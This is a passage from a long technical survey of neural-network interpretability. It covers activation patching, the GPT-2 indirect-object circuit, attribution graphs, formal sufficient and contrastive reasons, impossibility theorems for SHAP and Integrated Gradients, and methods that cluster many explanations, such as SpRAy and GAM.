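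Later work has done more to reinterpret the maps than to restore confidence in them. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they show which input information the network used, not how much each input counted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, still lists failure on such randomisation tests as a typical problem of modified backward rules.

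### Class contrasts in a hidden layer

One can also start with the activations of a hidden layer and work out what they represent. Herdt and Otero Baguer do this to find the six photo patches they use to explain a class. They take up to 60 photos that the network assigns to the class and record one layer's activations at each location. They weight each location by its attribution for the class and drop those with negative attribution. Non-negative matrix factorisation then summarises the remaining activations as mixtures of six basic patterns. For each pattern, the program searches all the photos in the validation set for the patch with the most similar activations.

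To test an explanation, they stack the six patches into one image and check whether the network assigns it to the class. Patches from photos of basketballs might pass simply because they show basketballs, so in a stricter version they use only photos that the network assigns to other classes. For "basketball", the replacements came from photos it had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, and the network still labelled the stack "basketball". With a standard ResNet50, this worked for 71% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

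| Layer of ResNet50 | Patches from any photo | No photos assigned to the class |
|---|---|---|
| **An earlier layer** | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| **The last convolutional layer** | 94.1% | 71.0% |

The 71% is good evidence that the six patterns together are enough for most classes, and that the network doesn't need them in their usual arrangement. It doesn't show that the network needs all six, or how the remaining layers combine them. Herdt and Otero Baguer also point out that their procedure could automatically construct adversarial examples. More importantly, the test applies only to explanations of single classes.

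For contrasts, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden activations typical of one class from those typical of another. The direction across the classifier's boundary plays a similar role to the contrastive direction in the last layer, but it doesn't come from the network's own weights, so it might reflect a difference that the network doesn't use. To check, the researchers shifted the activations of photos from one class towards another and recorded the best result from ten step sizes. The prediction switched to the intended class for 34.3% of class pairs with the standard ResNet50 and for 79.5% with a version trained to resist adversarial examples. The pairs were chosen at random, so most were probably quite dissimilar, and the figures are little guide to pairs such as husky and malamute.

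They did examine that pair separately, in the version trained to resist adversarial examples. The patches that favoured malamute over husky included grass and the tops of human heads, neither of which had appeared in the explanation of "malamute" alone. The researchers then pasted a person into 60 photos that the network had labelled as huskies:

| | Original photos | With a person | With a black shape instead |
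|---|---|---|---|
| **Husky** | 0.377 | 0.265 | 0.342 |
| **Malamute** | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.189 |

Covering part of the photo doesn't explain the change, since the black shape slightly lowered both probabilities. But the researchers used only one cut-out person, from a photo the network had labelled "malamute", so something else about the cut-out may have contributed.

### Replacing an activation

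Activation patching is a more direct test, because it replaces an activation with the value that the same network computed for a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a language model continues with "Paris" and "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
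2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers and positions to locate this information.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome. Suppose it is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 for the Colosseum prompt, and a patch raises the Colosseum value to 2. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the two prompts.

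Patching also distinguishes the two tiny networks without using fractions. If we run the comparing network on (1, 0) but replace its first unit's activation with the one from (0, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0. In the counting network, the same replacement changes nothing, because both inputs produce the same activations.

The choice of measure affects the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject seemed more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference for exploratory work because it shows partial effects that don't change the top answer and is close to a sum of the contributions of the model's parts.

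### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

The best-known circuit found in this way comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, continues a text that mentions two names and then repeats one, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

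GPT-2 is a transformer, like most language models today. For each token, it keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these activations. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, in proportions called attention. Blocks called MLPs process each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They replaced a head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along selected paths, so that they could see which later parts depended on it. This led them to three main steps:

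1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this signal and reduce the attention that the next group pays to "John".
3. The "name mover" heads pay most attention to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Patching also showed that the early heads in the first step mainly pass a name's position to the second step, rather than the name itself. Changing the signal about the position of the first "John" had at least 88% of the effect of patching the second group of heads directly, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. A heat map of the input could at most have shown that the word "John" mattered.

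The complete circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. The circuit works by detecting repetition, so they tried to mislead the model by inserting a sentence that mentioned Mary again. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

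### What the logit difference misses

The average probability of the right name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", so "John" typically has a probability of one or two percent, and about half goes to other tokens. A head that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, so the circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it expects a name at all. *How to use and interpret activation patching* presents this insensitivity as an advantage, since it lets researchers exclude what they don't want to study.

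The replacement sentences also call for a name, so a head's average output over them still contains the information that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues chose these sentences partly to preserve this kind of information, and they left the MLPs in place. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit doesn't describe.

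Patching can also miss parts that become active only when others fail. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, expecting the model to break down, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. The husky's collar and name tag provided duplicate evidence in a similar way.

A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour without containing everything the model can use to produce it. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F that remained:

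|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This number should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a targeted search found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Reproducing the logit difference is therefore a weak test of whether a circuit is complete.

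### Attribution graphs

A single attention head or MLP can have many unrelated roles, which makes it hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) therefore traces smaller units called features. It introduces attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the model's output for a single prompt. To make these graphs, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

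For a given prompt, the program replaces the MLPs with these features and adds correction terms so that the activations and outputs match the original exactly. It also fixes the attention and the normalisation at their original values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later feature t. The same formula gives a feature's direct effect on a logit. Because the full graph can have millions of connections, the program keeps only the features with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of them, at the cost of explaining 20% less of the behaviour.

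For one prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer model gave "basketball" a 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. Suppressing the features at the start of either path changed the basketball logit a lot but changed the other path relatively little.

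This graph shows both what basketball and football share and what separates them. For a purely contrastive graph, one would make the difference between the two logits the target. The linear formula allows this, because a feature's direct effect on the difference is

aₛ · [w(s→fact) − w(s→foil)]

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and its PyPI documentation lists a demonstration with "specific logits or directions" as targets. A logit difference corresponds to a direction in the last representation, so the library should be able to use it as a target. In the Jordan example, however, features that raise both sports' logits equally would have no effect on the difference, and the program would probably remove them as unimportant. The ordinary graph is better for seeing how the model comes to name a sport.

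Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses, because the features might compute the right output differently from the original model. Without the correction terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model in only 50% of test prompts. The graphs predicted the effects of switching features off fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for effects between features. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the version with features, the results differed more with each layer.

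The fixed attention is another limitation, because a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the Mary and John circuit, the second group of heads changes where the name movers attend, so such a graph would leave out one of the three main steps. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this as a major missing piece and adds a way to break down attention too.

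### Do circuits carry over to other prompts?

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. In principle, the strength of the direct connection between two features is the same for every prompt. But many strong connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The researchers got clearer results by considering only features that were active for two-digit additions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. The same kinds of connections appeared across the set of 10,000 additions.

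For circuits made of heads and MLPs, there are broader tests. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made different versions of four simple tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary and John sentences. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on the other versions. Their measure was the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit reproduced. These are the results for 136 pairs of versions:

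| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the indirect object** | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| **Recalling which object is in which box** | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| **Addition** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Continuing a repeated sequence** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In most pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other version. In the box task, Rai and colleagues found a circuit using questions about the first object in the list. It reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's logit difference on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

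A circuit can also work well on a set of prompts without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama. This circuit reproduced 92% of the logit difference for addition and 70% for the boxes, which roughly matched or beat the circuits found for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit was useless for the boxes, and the box circuit reproduced only 12% of the logit difference for addition. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the combined circuit's score.

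Conversely, circuits with different parts can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five small Pythia models continue repeated sequences and varied only how common the tokens were. They found 75 circuits, which differed clearly between common and rare tokens. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens found different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small models that demonstrably used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

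These results are more consistent than they first seem. Both studies found that circuits carry over when the task is to continue a repeated sequence, and most of the failures that Rai and colleagues found involved other tasks. Both also suggest that comparing the parts of two circuits is a poor test of whether they do the same thing. Rai and colleagues found a typical overlap of 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways and 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is the better test.

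The results for grammar are also fairly favourable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that still works on other sentence patterns and on 36 pairs of new verbs. The only change that caused problems was adding an adverb before the verb.

There is less evidence about graphs of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs shared a core of features across prompts but differed outside that core. The core was most consistent for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features tied to particular words kept recurring, and less consistent for reasoning.

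## What explanations of single predictions imply about the whole function

Circuits belong to mechanism-level understanding. Function-level understanding concerns only the outputs, so a large enough collection of explanations of single predictions might seem enough for it. For classifiers with yes-or-no features, we can work out exactly what such a collection implies.

### Reasons for one input and for all inputs

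Suppose a bank's classifier receives three yes-or-no features of an applicant: an income (x₁), savings (x₂) and a guarantor (x₃). An output of 1 means that the bank grants the loan. Two possible rules are

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

g = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

Under f, an applicant needs an income and also savings, a guarantor, or both. Under g, an income is enough, and so are savings together with a guarantor.

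In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use two kinds of reason for a single prediction. A set of features is a local sufficient reason if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is a local contrastive reason if changing only those features can change the prediction. For example, f grants the loan to an applicant with an income (feature 1), savings (feature 2) and a guarantor (feature 3). The set {1, 2} is sufficient because an income and savings secure the loan with or without a guarantor. The set {1} is contrastive because f refuses anyone without an income. In general, a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason. With only two possible outputs, the foil is always the other output.

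A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a local sufficient reason for every input, so knowing the values of those features is always enough to determine the prediction. A set of features is a global contrastive reason, as {1, 2} is for f, if for every input, changing the values of those features can change the prediction.

### Two rules with the same summary

Bassan and colleagues prove a duality theorem that connects local and global explanations. A smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from every local contrastive reason, across all inputs, is a smallest global sufficient reason. If a set S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason changes a prediction while every feature in S keeps its value, so S is not sufficient for that input. If S shares a feature with every contrastive reason, no change outside S can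 alter any prediction, so S is sufficient for every input. The theorem also holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped.

The table lists the contrastive reasons for both rules, leaving out any that contain a smaller one.

| Input (x₁x₂x₃) | Output of f | Contrastive reasons for f | Output of g | Contrastive reasons for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **000** | 0 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 0 | {1}, {2, 3} |
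| **001** | 0 | {1} | 0 | {1}, {2} |
| **010** | 0 | {1} | 0 | {1}, {3} |
| **011** | 0 | {1} | 1 | {2}, {3} |
| **100** | 0 | {2}, {3} | 1 | {1} |
| **101** | 1 | {1}, {3} | 1 | {1} |
| **110** | 1 | {1}, {2} | 1 | {1} |
| **111** | 1 | {1}, {2, 3} | 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |

The sets {1}, {2} and {3} appear in both columns of reasons, so a set that shares a feature with each of them must contain all three features. The global sufficient reason is therefore {1, 2, 3} for both rules. Yet the rules differ on applicants who have only an income and on those who have everything except an income, so the global reason shows which features matter but doesn't determine the rule.

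Counting how often each reason occurs doesn't distinguish the two rules either. For both rules, {1} occurs six times, {2} and {3} twice each, and each of the three pairs once. The two columns differ only in which reason belongs to which input, and pooling the explanations discards this information.

The single-feature reasons in the table follow from a general argument. If a function is not constant, we can start from an input with output 0 and change one feature at a time until we reach an input with output 1. At least one of these changes must switch the output. The same argument applies to the features in any contrastive reason, so every contrastive reason contains a feature that can switch the output by itself at some input. The smallest global sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly the features that can do this for at least one input. There is only one such set, which is why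 Bassan and colleagues could prove that a function has a single minimal global sufficient reason.

A single prediction can have far more local reasons than the whole function has global ones. If a bank grants a loan to anyone with at least 10 of 20 favourable features, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient reasons, one for every choice of 10 features. The only global reason is the set of all 20. It is guaranteed to be the only one if every combination of values is possible. If savings and a guarantor always occurred together, knowing about one would reveal the other, and there could be two minimal global reasons.

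### How many explanations would fix the rule?

Explanations can determine the whole function if each one is paired with its input. Suppose someone knows, for every input, which single-feature changes switch the output, but has never seen an output. They can start from any input, change one feature at a time and track when the output switches. This gives them the complete function, except for which of the two outputs is 1.

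Knowing the predictions as well reduces the number of explained inputs needed, but not by much. Each explained input then determines its own output and those of its n neighbours, the inputs that differ from it in one feature. If any function is possible, determining the whole function therefore requires at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) explained inputs. For three features this is two, and the inputs 000 and 111 are enough to determine either bank rule. For 30 features it is more than 34 million.

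Knowing the form of the rule in advance can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) study a learner who asks about an input and receives its label, along with a nearest input that has the other label. A nearest input differs in as few features as possible, and the learner knows it was chosen this way. If the learner also knows that the rule only requires certain features to be present, one question is enough to identify the rule. For the rule "income AND guarantor", the nearest approved applicant to 000 is 101, which has exactly the two features in the rule. Two questions are enough if the rule is known to be a single AND or a single OR, with "not" allowed.

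The bank's rules f and g are only slightly more complicated. One can write f as a list of tests: refuse if there is no income, otherwise approve if there are savings, otherwise approve if there is a guarantor, otherwise refuse. The answer switches twice along this list. Mansouri and colleagues prove that for lists with up to two switches and m features, the learner needs at least 2^(m−2) − 1 questions in the worst case, or more than 268 million for 30 features. In the hard cases, two features can override all the others. For every input, the nearest one with the other label may then differ in one of these two features, so it reveals nothing about the rest of the rule.

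### The cost of finding reasons

How long it takes to compute a reason is a separate question. In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The table gives the results that Bassan and colleagues proved or collected for finding the size of a smallest sufficient reason. "Hard" means that no method solves the problem that quickly for every model of that kind unless P = NP, which is an open question.

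| Model | Reason for one input | Reason for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | Tractable | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| **Decision tree** | Hard (NP-complete) | Tractable |
| **Neural network** | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) showed that even checking a proposed reason for a neural network's prediction is hard. One counterexample proves that a set of features is not sufficient, but proving sufficiency requires showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction, and no known shortcut works for all networks. Finding a smallest reason is harder still, because there are exponentially many candidate sets and each needs such a check.

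Because the global reason is unique, a program can find it without searching through candidate sets. The program starts with all the features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves it out if the rest are still sufficient. Every order of removal leads to the same set. This takes one check per feature, and software for verifying neural networks can attempt these checks.

Linear models show the opposite pattern. For a single input, each feature makes a known contribution to the score, so a program can pick the features with the largest contributions. A global reason has to work for every input, but these contributions vary between inputs.

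These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. They also measure only how hard it is to find a reason. The global reason for a network is often easier to find than a smallest local one, partly because it shows only whether each feature ever matters.

### Reasons that usually hold

A feature belongs to the global sufficient reason even if it changes only one prediction among billions. The reason may therefore include nearly all the features, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They study a more lenient version, in which a reason only has to hold with a probability of at least δ. Let x and z be inputs drawn at random from the same distribution. A set S is a global probabilistic sufficient reason if

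average over x of Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on S) ≥ δ

In other words, two inputs that agree on the features in S must usually get the same prediction. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the probability that they get the same prediction under f is 53% when S is empty, 81% when S contains only income, and 88% when S contains income and savings. With δ at 80%, income alone is a sufficient reason.

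Adding a feature to S never lowers the global probability, because fixing a feature divides the inputs into smaller groups, and on average inputs in the same group get the same prediction at least as often as before. But adding a feature can lower the probability for a single prediction. For example, f refuses an applicant who has savings and a guarantor but no income. Since f refuses 62.5% of all applicants but only 50% of those with savings, adding savings to S lowers the probability of refusal.

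This difference greatly affects how hard it is to compute a minimal reason. If the probabilities are taken over a fixed dataset, a program can run the network once on each input, start with all the features, and remove one at a time as long as the global probability stays at or above δ. When no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be either, so the result is minimal. Bassan and colleagues show that this procedure is tractable for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including neural networks. For a single prediction, the same procedure may stop too early, because removing several features together can be possible even when removing any one of them is not. Finding a minimal local reason remains NP-hard for neural networks, even over a fixed dataset.

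The global reason is easy to compute here, but it isn't informative. The probabilities for f and g are the same whichever features S contains. With δ at 80%, the explanation of both rules shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {1}, which is simpler but gives even less information about how they differ. Minimal global reasons of this kind are also no longer unique, and some functions have exponentially many.

The fixed dataset creates another problem, because the exact colours of a few pixels are usually enough to tell 1,000 photos apart. If no two photos in the dataset agree on these pixels, each photo matches only itself, so the probability that matching photos get the same label is 100%. Those pixels would then be a sufficient reason for any network's prediction, even if the network assigned labels at random. The explanation would be correct for the dataset but wouldn't help predict the label of a new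 photo.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Attributions contain more detail than sets of features, because they give each feature a number. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined what these numbers imply about the model's behaviour near an input. Their main theorem covers two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP replaces some features with values from a dataset and measures how the output changes when a feature gets its actual value back. It averages this change over the possible sets of other features. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's total change.

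Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. They are also linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

These conditions make an attribution depend on what the model does far away from the input. Consider a model with a single feature, whose value is 0, and a baseline of −2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0 minus the output at −2. Suppose that between −1 and 1, model A outputs x and model B outputs −x, and that both output 0 at −2. The attribution is 0 for both, as it is for a third model whose output is always 0. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output, lowers B's, and leaves the third model's unchanged.

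The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models are varied enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Under these assumptions, a method that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour is not guaranteed to do better than chance. If it is right at least 80% of the time for every model of the first kind, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models of the second kind.

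Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where someone wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as a credit score, would increase the output. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would increase it. The second is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether the output responds at all to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The output may still respond to the watermark even if its attribution is zero.

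The theorem describes the worst case, so explanation methods could still do better on ordinary trained networks. To test this, the researchers trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and worked out the correct answers by changing the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method tested was close to guessing. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the theorem gives no reason to expect explanations of larger networks to be more reliable, since larger networks can represent even more functions.

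### Does subtracting the foil help?

The theorem also covers attributions of a logit difference, if the method is complete and linear, because the husky logit minus the wolf logit is a function that outputs a single number. In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version for models with several outputs, in which one can choose the attributions of all the outputs at once without changing the local behaviour. Even SHAP values for every logit would therefore leave the same uncertainty. Subtraction cancels anything added equally to both logits, but the difference can still behave one way near the photo and another way near the baseline.

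The theorem doesn't cover contrastive gradient × input or contrastive erasure, because their scores need not add up to the required total. This alone doesn't make them reliable. For example, a gradient doesn't show how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect correctly. The proofs assume features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect them to hold for features with more than a few distinct values, which would include pixels but not words that are either present or absent.

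One proposed solution is to test the model directly. Suppose a feature can vary by 0.05, the output never changes faster than the feature, and a change of 0.01 in the output would matter. If such a change occurs anywhere, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Eleven random tests would then have about a 91% chance of detecting a difference, and would never report one if the output stayed constant. The same approach works for a logit difference.

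The number of model runs a direct test needs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of the cases that matter takes roughly 20,000 runs. Direct tests therefore suit a specific question about a few features better than a general survey of the model.

### Adding up many explanations

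People who use SHAP often average the size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even when the average is exactly zero. In their example, the data points form a ring, and the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point although it clearly affects the output. SHAP combines feature values from different data points, so it also runs the model on inputs outside the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs for those inputs to hide the feature's effect.

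Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove when the inference is safe. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that the features take in the data, the model ignores that feature on all those combinations. In practice, one can shuffle each column of the data table separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that unusual combinations appear too. They show that a small average then justifies discarding the feature. But this establishes only that the feature has little effect, which is the same kind of knowledge a global sufficient reason provides.

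In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when an explanation of a tabular-data model's prediction is informative to someone who already knows that prediction and which kinds of function the model might be. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before. This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern in a tiny region is enough.

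A counterfactual input often provides no information about how the model labels other inputs. If the model could be any continuous function, knowing that one other input gets a different label rules out nothing about a random sample of further inputs, because some continuous function fits any finite set of points. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative, because every input closer to the original must then have the original label, but commonly used search programs don't provide this guarantee. Gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since the slope can change immediately beyond the point where it is measured.

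Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient, SHAP explanation or counterfactual without the guarantee is uninformative for such a broad class of functions, any finite number of them is uninformative too. It helps to limit how complicated the function can be. For example, if one knows how fast the model's score can change and what the counterfactual's score is, then inputs close to the counterfactual must share its label.

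However, the theorem concerns only what one can rule out with certainty, and a trained network is not an arbitrary function. A thousand explanations that all fit a simple rule could be good evidence for the rule if training makes exceptions unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic inference to future work.

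## Combining many explanations into a description of the model

Researchers often generalise from a sample of explanations, even without guarantees. They explain many predictions, group similar explanations, describe each group and, ideally, test the description by changing some inputs. Grouping matters because an average can hide what the network does. If snow adds 2 to the husky–wolf logit difference in half of the photos and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average contribution is zero, the same as if the network ignored snow.

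Averages can also mislead when nothing cancels out. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heat maps for photos of ships. In some photos the network relied most on the wheelhouse, and in others on the sails or the bow, but the average map highlighted the centre of the photo.

### Grouping heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sorted the maps into groups before looking at them. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

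1. Make a heat map for every photo of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside (spectral clustering).
4. Use a by-product of this calculation, the gaps between certain eigenvalues, to find classes with clearly separate groups, and show these to a person.

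For a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos, the method found four groups of maps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted a small source tag, a kind of copyright watermark, one in upright photos and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photos had this tag. Cutting it out made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it into a photo of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

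This well-known example is weaker evidence about deep networks than it may seem, because the classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique. A deep network trained for the same task hardly reacted when the tag was missing. The researchers had also noticed the tag in individual heat maps before using SpRAy. SpRAy did reveal a fault in the deep network that they had missed when they looked through heat maps of all 20 classes by hand. The network only accepted square images, so a program padded the borders of the photos, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

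A group of similar heat maps only suggests what the model relies on, because a person decides what the maps have in common. Pasting the tag into another photo tested that suggestion. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automated part of the search by scoring how clearly each class's heat maps separate into groups, so that people know which classes to inspect first. Someone still has to judge whether an unusual group indicates a fault.

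### Shares of a population

For tables of data, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed global attribution mapping (GAM), which also reports how many cases belong to each group. It removes the signs from each attribution and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. It then compares the attributions as weighted rankings of features. One of its two distance measures is

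D = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ(rᵢ − sᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are feature i's shares in the two attributions, and rᵢ and sᵢ are its ranks. The program then picks a few actual attributions as the centres of groups, assigns every other attribution to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. To choose the number of groups, it compares how similar the attributions are within and between groups.

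Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which feature A determined the class of half the cases and feature B that of the other half. GAM split 2,000 cases into groups of 953 and 1,047, and ranked the correct feature as most important in each. When A determined the class of three quarters of the cases, the group with A ranked first contained 72% of all cases. On a real dataset of mushrooms, GAM ranked spore-print colour first for 54% of the sample and odour first for the rest.

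Removing the signs prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also groups them together. Income that counts for one applicant and against another looks the same if its share is equal. The distance measure also treats some reversals oddly. With two features, attributions of 99% to 1% and 1% to 99% are only 0.02 apart, while the near-ties 51% to 49% and 49% to 51% are 0.5 apart. The shares depend on the sample as well as the network, so mushrooms from another region could give a figure other than 54% for the same network.

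### Grouping foils by their explanations

Yin and Neubig grouped foils instead of inputs to find out which of GPT-2's choices between words depend on the same evidence. Their facts, or target words, were the ten most frequent words of each major part of speech, and their foils were the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For each target, they drew 500 random sentences from a collection of Wikipedia articles and computed a contrastive explanation for every combination of foil and sentence. Because this required five million explanations per target, they used the two gradient methods and left out erasure.

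They then joined each foil's 500 explanations into one long list of numbers. Because the sentences are the same for every foil, two lists are similar only if the same words matter in the same sentences. They grouped the lists with k-means, which works like GAM's grouping except that each centre is the average of its group.

Many of the groups followed grammar or meaning:

| Target | Some foils in one group | Apparent distinction |
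|---|---|---|
| **he** | she, her, herself, hers | Gender |
| **man** | fruit, ship, acid, glass, water | Animacy |
| **page** | tabs, pages, icons, boxes, doors | Number of the noun |
| **go** | causes, looks, needs, makes, says | Number of the verb |
| **black** | white, red, green, brown | Colour |
| **black** | Asian, Chinese, English, Italian | Origin or nationality |

The explanations in a group also show which words tend to influence predictions. Names and other gendered words helped GPT-2 predict the gender of a pronoun, and when it predicted the wrong one, the text often contained a gender-neutral name or a name of the other gender. The verbs "dating" and "traced" favoured "back" over other adverbs.

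In GPT-2, the words that favour "he" over "she" largely also favour "he" over "her" and "hers", so one description covers many comparisons. This is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses cues across decisions, but weaker evidence that it reuses one internal feature, because several separate features could respond to the same words.

The algebra of gradient × input shows another limit. Write e(t, f) for the explanation of target t against foil f in one sentence. For two foils f and g, the score of word i differs by

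eᵢ(t, f) − eᵢ(t, g) = ∇ᵢ(z_g − z_f) · xᵢ

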